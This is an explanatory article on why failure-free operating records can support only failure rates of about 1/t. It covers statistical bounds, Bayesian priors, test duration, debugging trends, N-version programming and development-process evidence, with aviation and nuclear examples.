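# Failure-free operation as evidence of ultra-high software reliability

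## What ultra-high reliability means for software

Failure-free operation is a period of use or realistic testing in which observers see no failure of the relevant kind. Engineers and regulators treat it as evidence that software is reliable. It is good evidence for an ordinary program but much weaker evidence for software on which many lives depend, where the requirement can be less than one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). Requirements from roughly 10^-7 down to 10^-12 failures per hour or per use are usually called ultra-high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) set the threshold for ultra-high reliability at 10^-7 failures per hour and called rates of 10^-3 to 10^-6 "moderate reliability".

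### Why a deterministic program fails at random

A failure is an event in which the system stops or does something other than what it should. A fault is the defect that makes the failure possible. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes much the same distinction in its guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation an "error", which may cause a failure but does not count as one.

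Hardware fails mostly because parts wear out or break, and software does neither. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) calls software "pure design". Every software failure therefore results from somebody's mistake, and the fault stays in the program until somebody removes it. Given the same input and the same internal state, a faulty program fails in the same way every time. Reliability engineers call such failures "systematic" for this reason, and newcomers often conclude that probability doesn't apply, since the program is either right or wrong.

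Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, rejects that conclusion. A software fault behaves deterministically, but users experience a sequence of failures, and its timing depends on when the outside world next supplies an input that triggers the fault. Nobody can predict all future inputs, and nobody knows which untried inputs would cause a failure, since developers who knew would correct the program.

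A software fault can stay hidden through millions of hours of flight, as one did in the Airbus A330. The aircraft's flight control computers take readings of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) from three separate units. If one of the two main readings jumped away from the others, the software ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well except when a unit produced several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. On 7 October 2008 a unit on Qantas flight 72 did so, and the computers pitched the aircraft nose-down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, none of which revealed the problem. Investigators knew of no other case in over 28 million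 flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340.

British air traffic control had a similar failure on 28 August 2023. Its software for converting flight plans from one format to another had handled more than 15 million plans since September 2018. The software shut itself down when it received a valid plan with a combination of six attributes, involving two waypoints with the same name. NATS, the company that runs the service, found that the software would have processed the plan if any one of the six had been absent.

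NATS also maintains that the software behaved as it should, because shutting down kept possibly wrong data from reaching controllers. If only safety failures count, there was no failure that day, but there was one if interruptions of service count too. Assessors therefore have to decide which kind of failure they mean before they call any record failure-free.

### Rates, demands and missions

The natural measure of reliability for a system that works continuously is its failure rate, λ, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Flight control software is the standard example, and its required failure rate is usually given as 10^-9 per hour.

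Other systems need to act only occasionally. A reactor protection system must shut the reactor down when the plant gets into a dangerous state, and hours spent idle are little evidence that it will. Its reliability is therefore measured by the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act correctly on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. According to Littlewood, the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to have a pfd of 10^-3. Some other reactor systems have a requirement of 10^-4. These requirements are much less demanding than those for aircraft.

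A third measure is the probability of surviving a mission, which suits activities with a natural beginning and end, such as a single flight. At a constant rate of 10^-9 per hour, the chance of the failure occurring during a ten-hour flight is about 10^-8. If the requirement is 10^-9 for the whole flight, the hourly rate has to be ten times lower. Counting by flights is also practical because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, safety-related failures of flight control are most likely at take-off and landing, so an hourly average doesn't show when the risk is highest.

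Each of these numbers depends not only on the program but also on its operational profile, the frequencies with which different inputs and conditions occur in real use. Two sites can run the same operating system and find it reliable to very different degrees because they use it differently. Testers cannot remove this dependence by testing everything, because for all but trivial programs the possible combinations of inputs outnumber any feasible set of tests by many orders of magnitude (Musa and Ackerman, *Quantifying Software Validation*, 1989). Nor can they safely interpolate between the inputs they test. Software lacks the continuity that lets us infer that a bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, so a program can handle one input correctly and fail on the one next to it.

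### Two models of failure

Almost all the mathematics in this field starts from one of two simple models. The model for demands is the Bernoulli process, in which each demand fails with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The probability of n demands without a failure is therefore (1 − p)^n.

A Poisson process models failures in continuous operation. Failures arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and the number in one period is independent of the number in any separate period. The chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt).

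The per-input and continuous-time models of failure are closely related. Butler and Finelli start from a control program that reads its inputs K times an hour and fails on each reading with probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which for small p is approximately 1 − e^(−Kpt), the probability of at least one failure in a Poisson process with rate λ = Kp. Real-time programs commonly run 10 to 100 cycles a second. At 10 cycles a second, K is 36,000, so a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour corresponds to a failure probability of only about 3 × 10^-14 per cycle.

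Both models rest on assumptions about the inputs. *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) states them for a model of this family. Each input comes independently from one fixed usage distribution, and the machine is in the same internal state each time. Miller thought these assumptions might suit some batch programs, but not real-time control. Flight 72 supports his doubt. The faulty unit kept sending spikes, and the aircraft pitched down a second time 2 minutes 41 seconds after the first, which would be very unlikely if failures were independent and came once in 28 million hours.

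Littlewood and Strigini still find the Poisson model plausible for critical software because the analyst cares only about the time to the first failure, so it matters little how faults interact or whether one hides another. That seems right, but it doesn't support the assumption of a stable profile. If operators start flying different routes or feeding the program different data, p and λ change too, and Butler and Finelli observe that a changing failure probability needs even more testing than a constant one.

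### The chance of failure and the assessor's uncertainty

λ is never known exactly. Bayesian statistics deals with this by treating probability as a measure of an observer's belief. The assessor begins with a prior, the probabilities they assign to the possible values of λ before seeing the operating record. The likelihood of each value is the probability of the observed record if that value were true. The assessor multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probabilities they assign after seeing the record.

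In an example from Miller, an assessor is 99% sure that a program never fails and assigns the remaining 1% probability to a fault that causes failures at a rate of 10^-6 per hour. The program then runs for a million hours without failing. A perfect program would do this with probability 1, and the faulty one with probability e^(−1), or 0.368. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and 0.01 × 0.368 = 0.00368. Dividing the second product by the sum of the two gives a 0.37% probability of the fault, down from 1%. A failure-free run of 100,000 hours would have lowered it only to 0.91%.

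Miller's example involves two different probabilities. The rate of 10^-6 per hour describes how the faulty program would behave in its environment. The 1% describes the assessor's knowledge, and further evidence can change it without any change to the program. Combining the two into one average hides this distinction. Before any testing, the average rate is 0.01 × 10^-6, or 10^-8 per hour. A program known to fail at exactly 10^-8 per hour has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 million hours. Miller's program has only about a 1% chance of failing in that time, but if it does have the fault, its users can expect around a hundred failures. A useful claim about reliability therefore needs both a bound on the failure rate and a degree of confidence that the true rate lies below it.

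### Where the extreme numbers come from

According to FAA guidance, the aviation figure of 10^-9 per flight hour began as a budget for Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. It decided that such accidents on Concorde should stay below 10^-7 per hour in total. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or 10^-9 per hour.

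The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and its current guidance keeps the number as the top step of a scale:

| Effect of the failure condition | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Probable | about 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Remote | about 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | about 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | about 10^-9 or less |

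"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. The acceptable rate depends on the severity class. One pitch-down in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10^-8 per hour, which the ATSB found acceptable under the certification rules because it classed the Qantas accident as hazardous. For a catastrophic condition, the same rate would be about 36 times the allowed maximum.

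It is less clear how far the 10^-9 figure applies to software, because aviation regulators decided not to put numbers on software errors. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the figure really comes from a risk analysis, it has to cover every cause of the failure, including design faults.

The even stricter figure of 10^-12 failures per hour, or one failure in about 114 million years, is less well sourced. Littlewood and Strigini gave it in 1993, without a source, as the requirement for a safety-critical processor in urban trains. In 2000, Littlewood wrote only that people had "mentioned" it for some railway applications.

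A limit of 10^-9 failures per hour no longer looks excessive when it is applied to a whole fleet. In Miller's calculation, an aircraft with a thirty-year life flies on about 10,000 days, for at most 10 hours a day, which makes 100,000 hours. A thousand aircraft accumulate 10^8 hours. At 10^-9 per hour the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the Poisson model gives a probability of e^(−0.1), about 0.90, that none occurs. So even when the system meets its requirement exactly, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the fleet will suffer at least one catastrophic failure from this cause. Littlewood and Strigini argue from this that the requirement is reasonable, given that the system is probably one of many critical ones on board. If all hundred failure conditions in the Concorde budget were exactly at their limits, the expected number of catastrophes for the same fleet would be ten.

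### Achieving reliability and demonstrating it

Showing that software fails this rarely is a separate task from building it. Some software has come fairly close in service. Littlewood and Strigini cite measurements on control and monitoring systems that gave 4 × 10^-8 failures per hour for functions that could affect safety, and a tentative analysis of FAA records that put some avionics software between 10^-7 and 10^-8. But those figures became available only after long use, and a regulator has to decide before an aircraft carries passengers. Littlewood and Strigini conclude in their 1993 paper that a developer who reached an ultra-high target would not know it until the product had been through "a very great deal of operational use".

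Even the fleet of a thousand aircraft would take a long time to show whether its software met the 10^-9 requirement. It would fly about 33 million hours in its first ten years. A failure-free decade would be likely either way, with probability 0.97 if the software met the requirement and 0.72 if it were ten times worse.

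## How much a failure-free record can show

A record longer than the fleet's first ten years would distinguish adequate from inadequate software more clearly. A record of t hours without a failure supports a claimed failure rate of about 1/t per hour and no lower, so the claimed rate determines the length needed. Classical and Bayesian statisticians both reach this result, but they derive and interpret it differently.

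### The classical bound

A classical statistician looks for failure rates that would make the record surprising. Under the Poisson model, software with failure rate λ gets through t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for λ gives

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/t, a failure-free record of length t would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. So 3/t is an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to ln(100)/t, or about 4.6/t.

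The rule for demands follows in the same way from (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so a claim that the pfd is below p needs about 3/p clean demands for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility company that used this rule for a nuclear reactor's software-based protection system. The system had to have a pfd of 10^-3, and the plan was to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is more than the exact minimum of 4,603 for 99% confidence.

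Testing works well at this level. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), written for the European Space Agency, a synchronisation bug that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch had more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on any mission. By the 3/p rule, about 300 realistic simulated missions without a failure would have ruled out such a bug with 95% confidence.

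The same rule becomes impractical when the requirement is much stricter. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies it to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems that ranks safety functions on four levels. A function that runs continuously at the highest level must fail less than once in 10^8 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 × 10^8 failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for a single copy. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at this level, but another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

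Daniels and Tudor argued in 2022 that treating software execution as a Bernoulli process is "flawed". Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples don't meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process. This reply defends the arithmetic, but an assessor still has to show that the software in question meets those conditions.

The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above 3/t would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that this particular program is good enough. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the requirement is met, but that is strictly a Bayesian statement and needs a prior.

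### What the record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian calculation because it directly gives the probability that the software will survive a further period of use, which is something people care about. They express the assessor's prior beliefs about λ as a gamma distribution, Gam(a, b), with density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) and mean a/b. The parameters act roughly like a number of failures, a, already observed in b hours, so large values represent firm beliefs.

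Suppose the software then runs for t0 hours without failing. The likelihood of that record is e^(−λt0). Multiplying the prior by it gives λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+t0)λ), which is another gamma distribution with b + t0 in place of b. Each clean hour therefore adds one to b and leaves a unchanged, whereas each failure would add one to a. Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over this posterior gives the chance of no failure in the next t hours:

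P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a

An assessor who wants to start without an opinion can treat all values of λ as equally likely. This is the flat prior, and it corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then becomes

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t0/(t0 + t)

For an assessor with this prior, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. These chances depend only on the ratio of the future period to the failure-free period already observed, so the software always has an even chance of repeating its failure-free record, however long it is. The assessor would therefore need to see 10^9 failure-free hours before claiming that the software has an even chance of surviving the next 10^9 hours.

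An even chance is too low for the fleet of a thousand aircraft. To be 90% sure that the fleet will complete its 10^8 hours without this failure, the assessor must first see 9 × 10^8 hours of operation without it, which is nine times as much flying as the whole fleet will do in thirty years.

With a flat prior, the Bayesian and classical bounds agree. The posterior density is t0 e^(−λt0), and the probability that λ exceeds some value x is e^(−x·t0). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives 3/t0 again. The bound is now a probability statement about λ, but only for someone who accepts the flat prior. For demands, the two methods differ by one test, with Littlewood and Wright getting 4,602 failure-free demands from the Bayesian calculation, compared with the classical 4,603.

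With a flat prior and t hours of failure-free operation, the expected failure rate is 1/t, the software has an even chance of running another t hours without failure, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/t at 95% confidence and 4.6/t at 99%. "About 1/t" is shorthand for these results. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% for the same bound takes about 50% more testing. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing, and ultra-high reliability requirements are usually several orders of magnitude beyond what feasible testing can show.

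### Priors meant to express ignorance

The flat prior is a strange way to represent ignorance. It makes a rate between one and two failures per hour as likely as a rate between zero and one, so it gives almost no weight to the tiny rates that matter for critical software. Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic.

A prior proportional to 1/λ looks more sensible. It gives every factor of ten the same weight, so a rate between 10^-9 and 10^-8 is as likely as one between 10^-3 and 10^-2. It is also the limiting form of Gam(a, b) as a and b approach zero, which seems right for an assessor with no earlier experience. If x failures occur in t0 hours, the posterior is Gam(x, t0), whose mean, x/t0, is the observed number of failures per hour.

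This prior breaks down when x is zero. The posterior is then proportional to e^(−λt0)/λ, and the area under that curve is infinite, so no rescaling can make the total equal one. Failure-free hours make high rates less likely, but they hardly affect rates far below 1/t0, where e^(−λt0) is almost exactly 1. There are infinitely many factors of ten below 1/t0, and each keeps almost its full weight. In the predictive formula, the probability of surviving any future period approaches 1 as a approaches zero, even after a single failure-free hour. One observed failure would prevent this, because the likelihood would then include a factor of λ that cancels the 1/λ.

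The Jeffreys prior lies between these two. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) lists it among the standard ways to get a cautious estimate when no failure has occurred. For a failure rate λ, it is proportional to 1/√λ, or Gam(½, 0). The chance of surviving t more hours is then √(t0/(t0 + t)), so the software has an even chance of lasting another 3t0 hours, and the 95% bound on λ is about 1.9/t0. These figures are better than those from the flat prior by at most a factor of three. Littlewood and Strigini point out more generally that arguments over how to represent ignorance cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

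*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) develops estimates of the same kind for software tested one input at a time. (This is Keith Miller, not the Miller who made the fleet calculation.) Its formulas combine random test results with prior assumptions and information about how often different inputs occur, and an assessor can adjust the estimate if the expected pattern of use changes. In the simplest Bayesian case, with a flat prior on p, the expected failure probability after n clean tests is 1/(n + 2). A thousand clean tests give an estimate of about one in a thousand, even though the observed proportion of failures is zero.

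Dividing the inputs into classes can greatly increase the estimated probability of failure. Suppose that a tester sorts the inputs into ten equally common classes, runs 100 of the 1,000 tests on each and gives each class its own flat prior. The estimate is then 1/102 for each class and for the whole program, nearly ten times the estimate from the same tests without classes. Littlewood and Strigini, who credit the finding to Miller and colleagues, explain in their 1997 guidelines that separate priors treat success in one class as no evidence about the others. This is usually too pessimistic, because the classes share code and the same people wrote the program. Two assessors who both claim to know nothing can also reach estimates that differ by nearly a factor of ten, if only one of them divides the inputs into classes.

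### How strong the prior has to be

An assessor who knows something about the software can use a more informative prior. Littlewood and Strigini used a deliberately modest example to test how much this helps. The software has run for 10^3 hours without failing, and the requirement is a 0.5 chance that it will run for another 10^6 hours without failing. With a flat prior, the chance is only about 0.001. They asked what the assessor would have to believe beforehand to raise it to 0.5.

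The prior has to satisfy

((b + 10^3)/(b + 10^3 + 10^6))^a = 1/2

Since b is positive, a must be greater than about 0.1003. One solution close to this limit is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. With these values and no test hours, the formula gives a 0.458 chance of surviving 10^6 hours. The assessor was already almost this confident before the test, and a thousand hours without failure raised the probability only from 0.458 to 0.5. For solutions with larger values of a, the test raises the probability even less. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the probability before the test is 0.499.

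An assessor might have good reasons for such a prior, and Littlewood and Strigini insist only that it have a scientific basis. But those reasons have to come from something other than the thousand hours of testing. If a report mentioned only the failure-free test and the final probability of 0.5, readers would credit the test with a conclusion that came almost entirely from the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against hiding the main assumption in this way by using the worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs.

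### Test time and the number of copies

Testers can shorten a test by running many copies of the system at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take for a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, which means an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. If n copies run until r failures have occurred, and a fresh copy replaces each one that fails, the expected duration is 10^10 × r/n hours.

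The table shows their results for the first failure, with an added row for 1,000 copies calculated from the same formula. The last column is a separate calculation of the failure-free running time needed to show a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour with 95% confidence, which is about 3 × 10^9 hours in total.

| Copies running continuously | Expected wait for the first failure at 10^-10 per hour | Clean running needed to show 10^-9 per hour |
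|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 34,200 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 3,420 years |
| 1,000 | 1,140 years | 342 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years |

Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system. Aircraft in service provide more copies, but they don't fly around the clock. The fleet of a thousand aircraft would accumulate 3 × 10^9 hours in about 900 years.

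Stopping at the first failure also makes for a weak test. Suppose that the tester wants to accept a system that meets the target 95% of the time. The tester then rejects a system only if its first failure comes within 5.13 × 10^8 hours of total running. A system ten times worse would still pass with probability e^(−0.513), or about 0.60. Waiting for three failures cuts that probability to about 1%, but the expected test then takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. (The match with the 342 years in the table is a coincidence. The target here is ten times stricter and the number of copies ten times larger.)

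Running tests faster than real time can shorten the testing of some systems. If a mission involves Kt inputs and each test takes R seconds, the expected time to the first failure is R × Kt divided by the mission's failure probability. Butler and Finelli set R to a tenth of a second and the failure probability to 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. The expected time is then 1.14 million years for a system that reads ten inputs a second, 31.7 years for one that reads an input every hour, and 16 days for one that reads an input every month. This is one reason protection systems, which act rarely, are easier to assess than flight control systems. But Butler and Finelli consider even these figures optimistic, because slower systems usually do more work on each input and every answer has to be checked.

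The hours of different copies can be added together if all the copies run the same version of the software and face the same operational profile, and therefore have the same λ. If N copies each run for t hours, the chance that none fails is e^(−λt) raised to the power N, which is e^(−λNt), so only the total Nt matters. Separately written versions of a program that vote on each output do not count as copies.

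The copies' failures also have to be independent. A thousand copies that receive the same unusual input, such as a particular date, at the same moment provide only one test of that input. The failure rate must also stay constant as the software runs. If a counter overflows after 200 days of continuous operation, a thousand copies that each run for a month will accumulate 720,000 hours without reaching the overflow.

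Littlewood and Strigini's 1997 guidelines give the corresponding condition for spacecraft. Observing one mission for 1,000 seconds may be as informative as observing a thousand missions for one second each, and it costs less. It is less informative if chance events early in a mission, such as the loss of a subsystem, determine which commands the software receives from then on. A long record from one satellite then covers only one of the histories the software might encounter.

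An hour should count as failure-free only if a failure during it would have been detected. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection before an assessor uses the standard formulas. The 1997 guidelines give a correction for imperfect detection. If checks catch a fraction O of all failures, the observed failure rate is Oλ, and the 95% bound on λ becomes 3/(Ot). A fleet whose crews notice and report half of all failures therefore needs twice as many hours to support the same claim.

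### What one failure does to the claim

If a critical system fails during testing, a regulator will normally insist that the developers find and remove the fault. The question is then how much more testing the repaired system should have to pass.

In the reactor case, the regulator thought it conservative to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test, giving no credit for the demands it handled correctly before the failure. Littlewood and Wright object that this also ignores unfavourable evidence, since an early failure suggests that the software may be poor. If the rules allow unlimited attempts, even a system that nobody repairs will eventually pass. One with a pfd of exactly 10^-3 has about a 1% chance of handling 4,603 demands without failure, so it would need about a hundred attempts on average.

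Their alternative counts all the demands since testing began. The required total depends on the number of failures so far and not on when they occurred:

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10^-3 | Total demands for a 99% chance that the next 46 all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

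Under the rule in the middle column, if the system fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system has to complete another 5,635 demands, about a thousand more than the original test. A failure on the first demand raises this to 6,634, and a failure on the 4,602nd, the last of the original test, lowers it to 2,033. If the failure comes on demand 2,033, the second test is as long as the first.

There is also a practical reason why the timing of a failure doesn't change the total number of demands needed. The reactor's testers found it convenient to group similar simulated demands, for example by running all the pipe breaks of one type together. The first failure in such a sequence may not be the first in a properly random order, so the testers have to finish all 4,602 demands before they can draw a conclusion. If the system fails on one of them, they have to run 2,033 more.

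For continuously running software, the multipliers are almost the same. Claiming λ below 10^-3 per hour with 99% confidence requires 4,605 hours with no failure or 6,638 hours with one. At 10^-9 per hour, a single failure raises the requirement from 4.6 billion hours to 6.6 billion. Littlewood and Wright prefer the rule in the last column because this increase is surprisingly small.

Under that rule, the assessor asks for a high probability that the next demands will all succeed, instead of a bound on the pfd. With a flat prior, after j failures in t hours, the chance of no failure in the next s hours is (t/(t + s))^(j+1). To keep this probability fixed, t has to grow almost in proportion to j + 1, so the first failure roughly doubles the total test time required. Even a system that fails on demand 4,602 then has to complete another 4,627 demands, slightly more than the original test. The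 first failure also doubles the expected failure rate, from 1/t to 2/t.

Littlewood and Wright argue that a prediction is closer to what a regulator needs to know. Being 99% sure that the pfd is below 10^-3 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and the bound alone does not show how much higher. The prediction accounts for those worse possibilities. A rule based on it seems better for a safety-critical system, and it requires no extra testing if the system passes at the first attempt, because the first row is the same in both columns.

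Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright defend this as cautious if the repair works, because the removed fault may have contributed very little to the rate. But the assumption is not cautious if the repair introduces a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount. They acknowledge this problem but do not model it, so their totals include the hours before the repair as if the repaired program had run them.

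## Debugging records, redundancy, process and proof as substitutes for operating time

Littlewood and Wright's totals don't account for repairs, which usually make software fail less often. Reliability growth models do account for them, and are one of several proposed ways to claim a failure rate lower than about 1/t after t hours of operation. The other proposals add evidence from outside the operating record, such as alternative versions of the program, the developer's past successes or a mathematical proof.

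### Debugging records

A reliability growth model fits a trend to the times between successive failures in testing, with a repair after each failure, and estimates how reliable the program has become. No single model works for every program, but an analyst can try several on the same data, check how well each one predicted later failures, and keep the best. Littlewood and Strigini consider these models the most mature techniques in the field and often accurate, but only for fairly modest reliability targets.

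Their own example, which applied a growth model to test data from a command and control system, shows why. By the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units, so total test time was about 22 times the mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, the program had run for 74,364 units and the estimated mean was 1,054, which raised the ratio to about 70. Between those two points, test time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

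After 130 failures in a total test time of t, the growth model estimated a failure rate of about 70/t, compared with 1/t for a failure-free run of the same length. With a flat prior and no allowance for repairs, the estimate would be 131/t, so the growth model lowered the estimate by slightly less than a factor of two.

Littlewood and Strigini attribute the diminishing returns to differences between faults. Common inputs trigger some faults, so testers find and remove these early. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and removing each one improves the program less. Adams's 1984 study of large IBM systems supports this explanation. About a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Such a fault has a failure rate of about 2.3 × 10^-8 per hour, which is 23 times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure. A program with a hundred of them would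 fail about once in 50 years.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long debugging would take to reach an ultra-high target. They used data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms implies that each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter. The target was a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission with ten inputs a second, or 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. On the fitted line, the program reaches the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 10^14 inputs, or 340,000 years of testing in real time. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the trend continues unchanged over many orders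 of magnitude and that no repair introduces a new fault.

### Several versions of one program

Engineers can build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by running several in parallel. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Separate teams write N versions from the same specification, all versions run on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Some systems use only two versions and switch to a safe state when their results differ. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the results differed.

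If the versions fail independently, voting can replace a great deal of testing. When each of three versions fails on an input with probability p, the probability that at least two fail is about 3p². Butler and Finelli take p as 10^-6, which testers can show with 95% confidence in about three million runs without a failure. The voted system then fails with probability 3 × 10^-12 per execution, or about 10^-8 per hour at one execution a second. Without independence, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10^-2 per hour.

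In the best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

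Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, but the programs often failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have coincided on about 127 inputs, whereas the actual number was 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

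One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson thought programmers made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because of the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

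Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that differences in difficulty are enough to make versions fail together, even if the teams work entirely independently. Let d be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Two independently written versions both fail on that input with probability d². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = average of d² = p² + variance of d

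where p is the average of d. The probability equals p² only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that one input in a thousand is hard, that a version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and that it never fails on the others. Then p is 10^-4, and independence would predict a joint failure probability of 10^-8. The true figure is 0.001 × 0.1², or 10^-5, which is a thousand times higher.

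Voting still helps when failures are correlated. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1997 analysis by Hatton, who calculated from the 1986 data that a majority vote among three versions reduced failures by an average factor of 5 to 9. This gain is useful, but an ultra-high reliability requirement can call for reducing failures by a factor of thousands.

AI coding agents have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the experiment. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle that passes through three points, when the specification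 called for the smallest circle that encloses them. Changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent such shared mistakes. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would be about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

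No feasible experiment could establish that ultra-reliable programs fail independently. For such software, Butler and Finelli conclude, "negative results are possible, but never positive results." In their example, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, any two versions would fail together at a rate of about 10^-10 per hour. If the real rate of coincident failures were 10^-7 per hour, a hundred years of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failures. An analyst who then assumed independence would claim a system failure rate about 300 times too low. Researchers can disprove independence for programs that fail often enough to observe, as Knight and Leveson did.

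A more elaborate model that allows for some dependence doesn't solve the problem, because checking that its formula holds at very low failure rates takes as much testing as the formula was meant to save.

### A good development process

Assessors can also look at how well a developer's earlier products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, where success means meeting the ultra-high requirement. With a flat prior on that chance, after n successes in n attempts

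P(the next product succeeds) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Ten successes out of ten give a probability of 11/12 that the next product meets its target, which leaves about an 8% chance that it misses. It takes 98 successes in a row to reach 99%. Very few developers have completed that many comparable projects, and each success counts only if the product has already shown ultra-high reliability through very long use. An assessor could start with a much stronger belief in the method, but then another success would hardly change that belief.

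Even this calculation is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether an automatic landing system is similar enough to a fly-by-wire control system for experience with one to count for the other, and they know of no convincing way to measure the similarity. A good record also doesn't always last. The US Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

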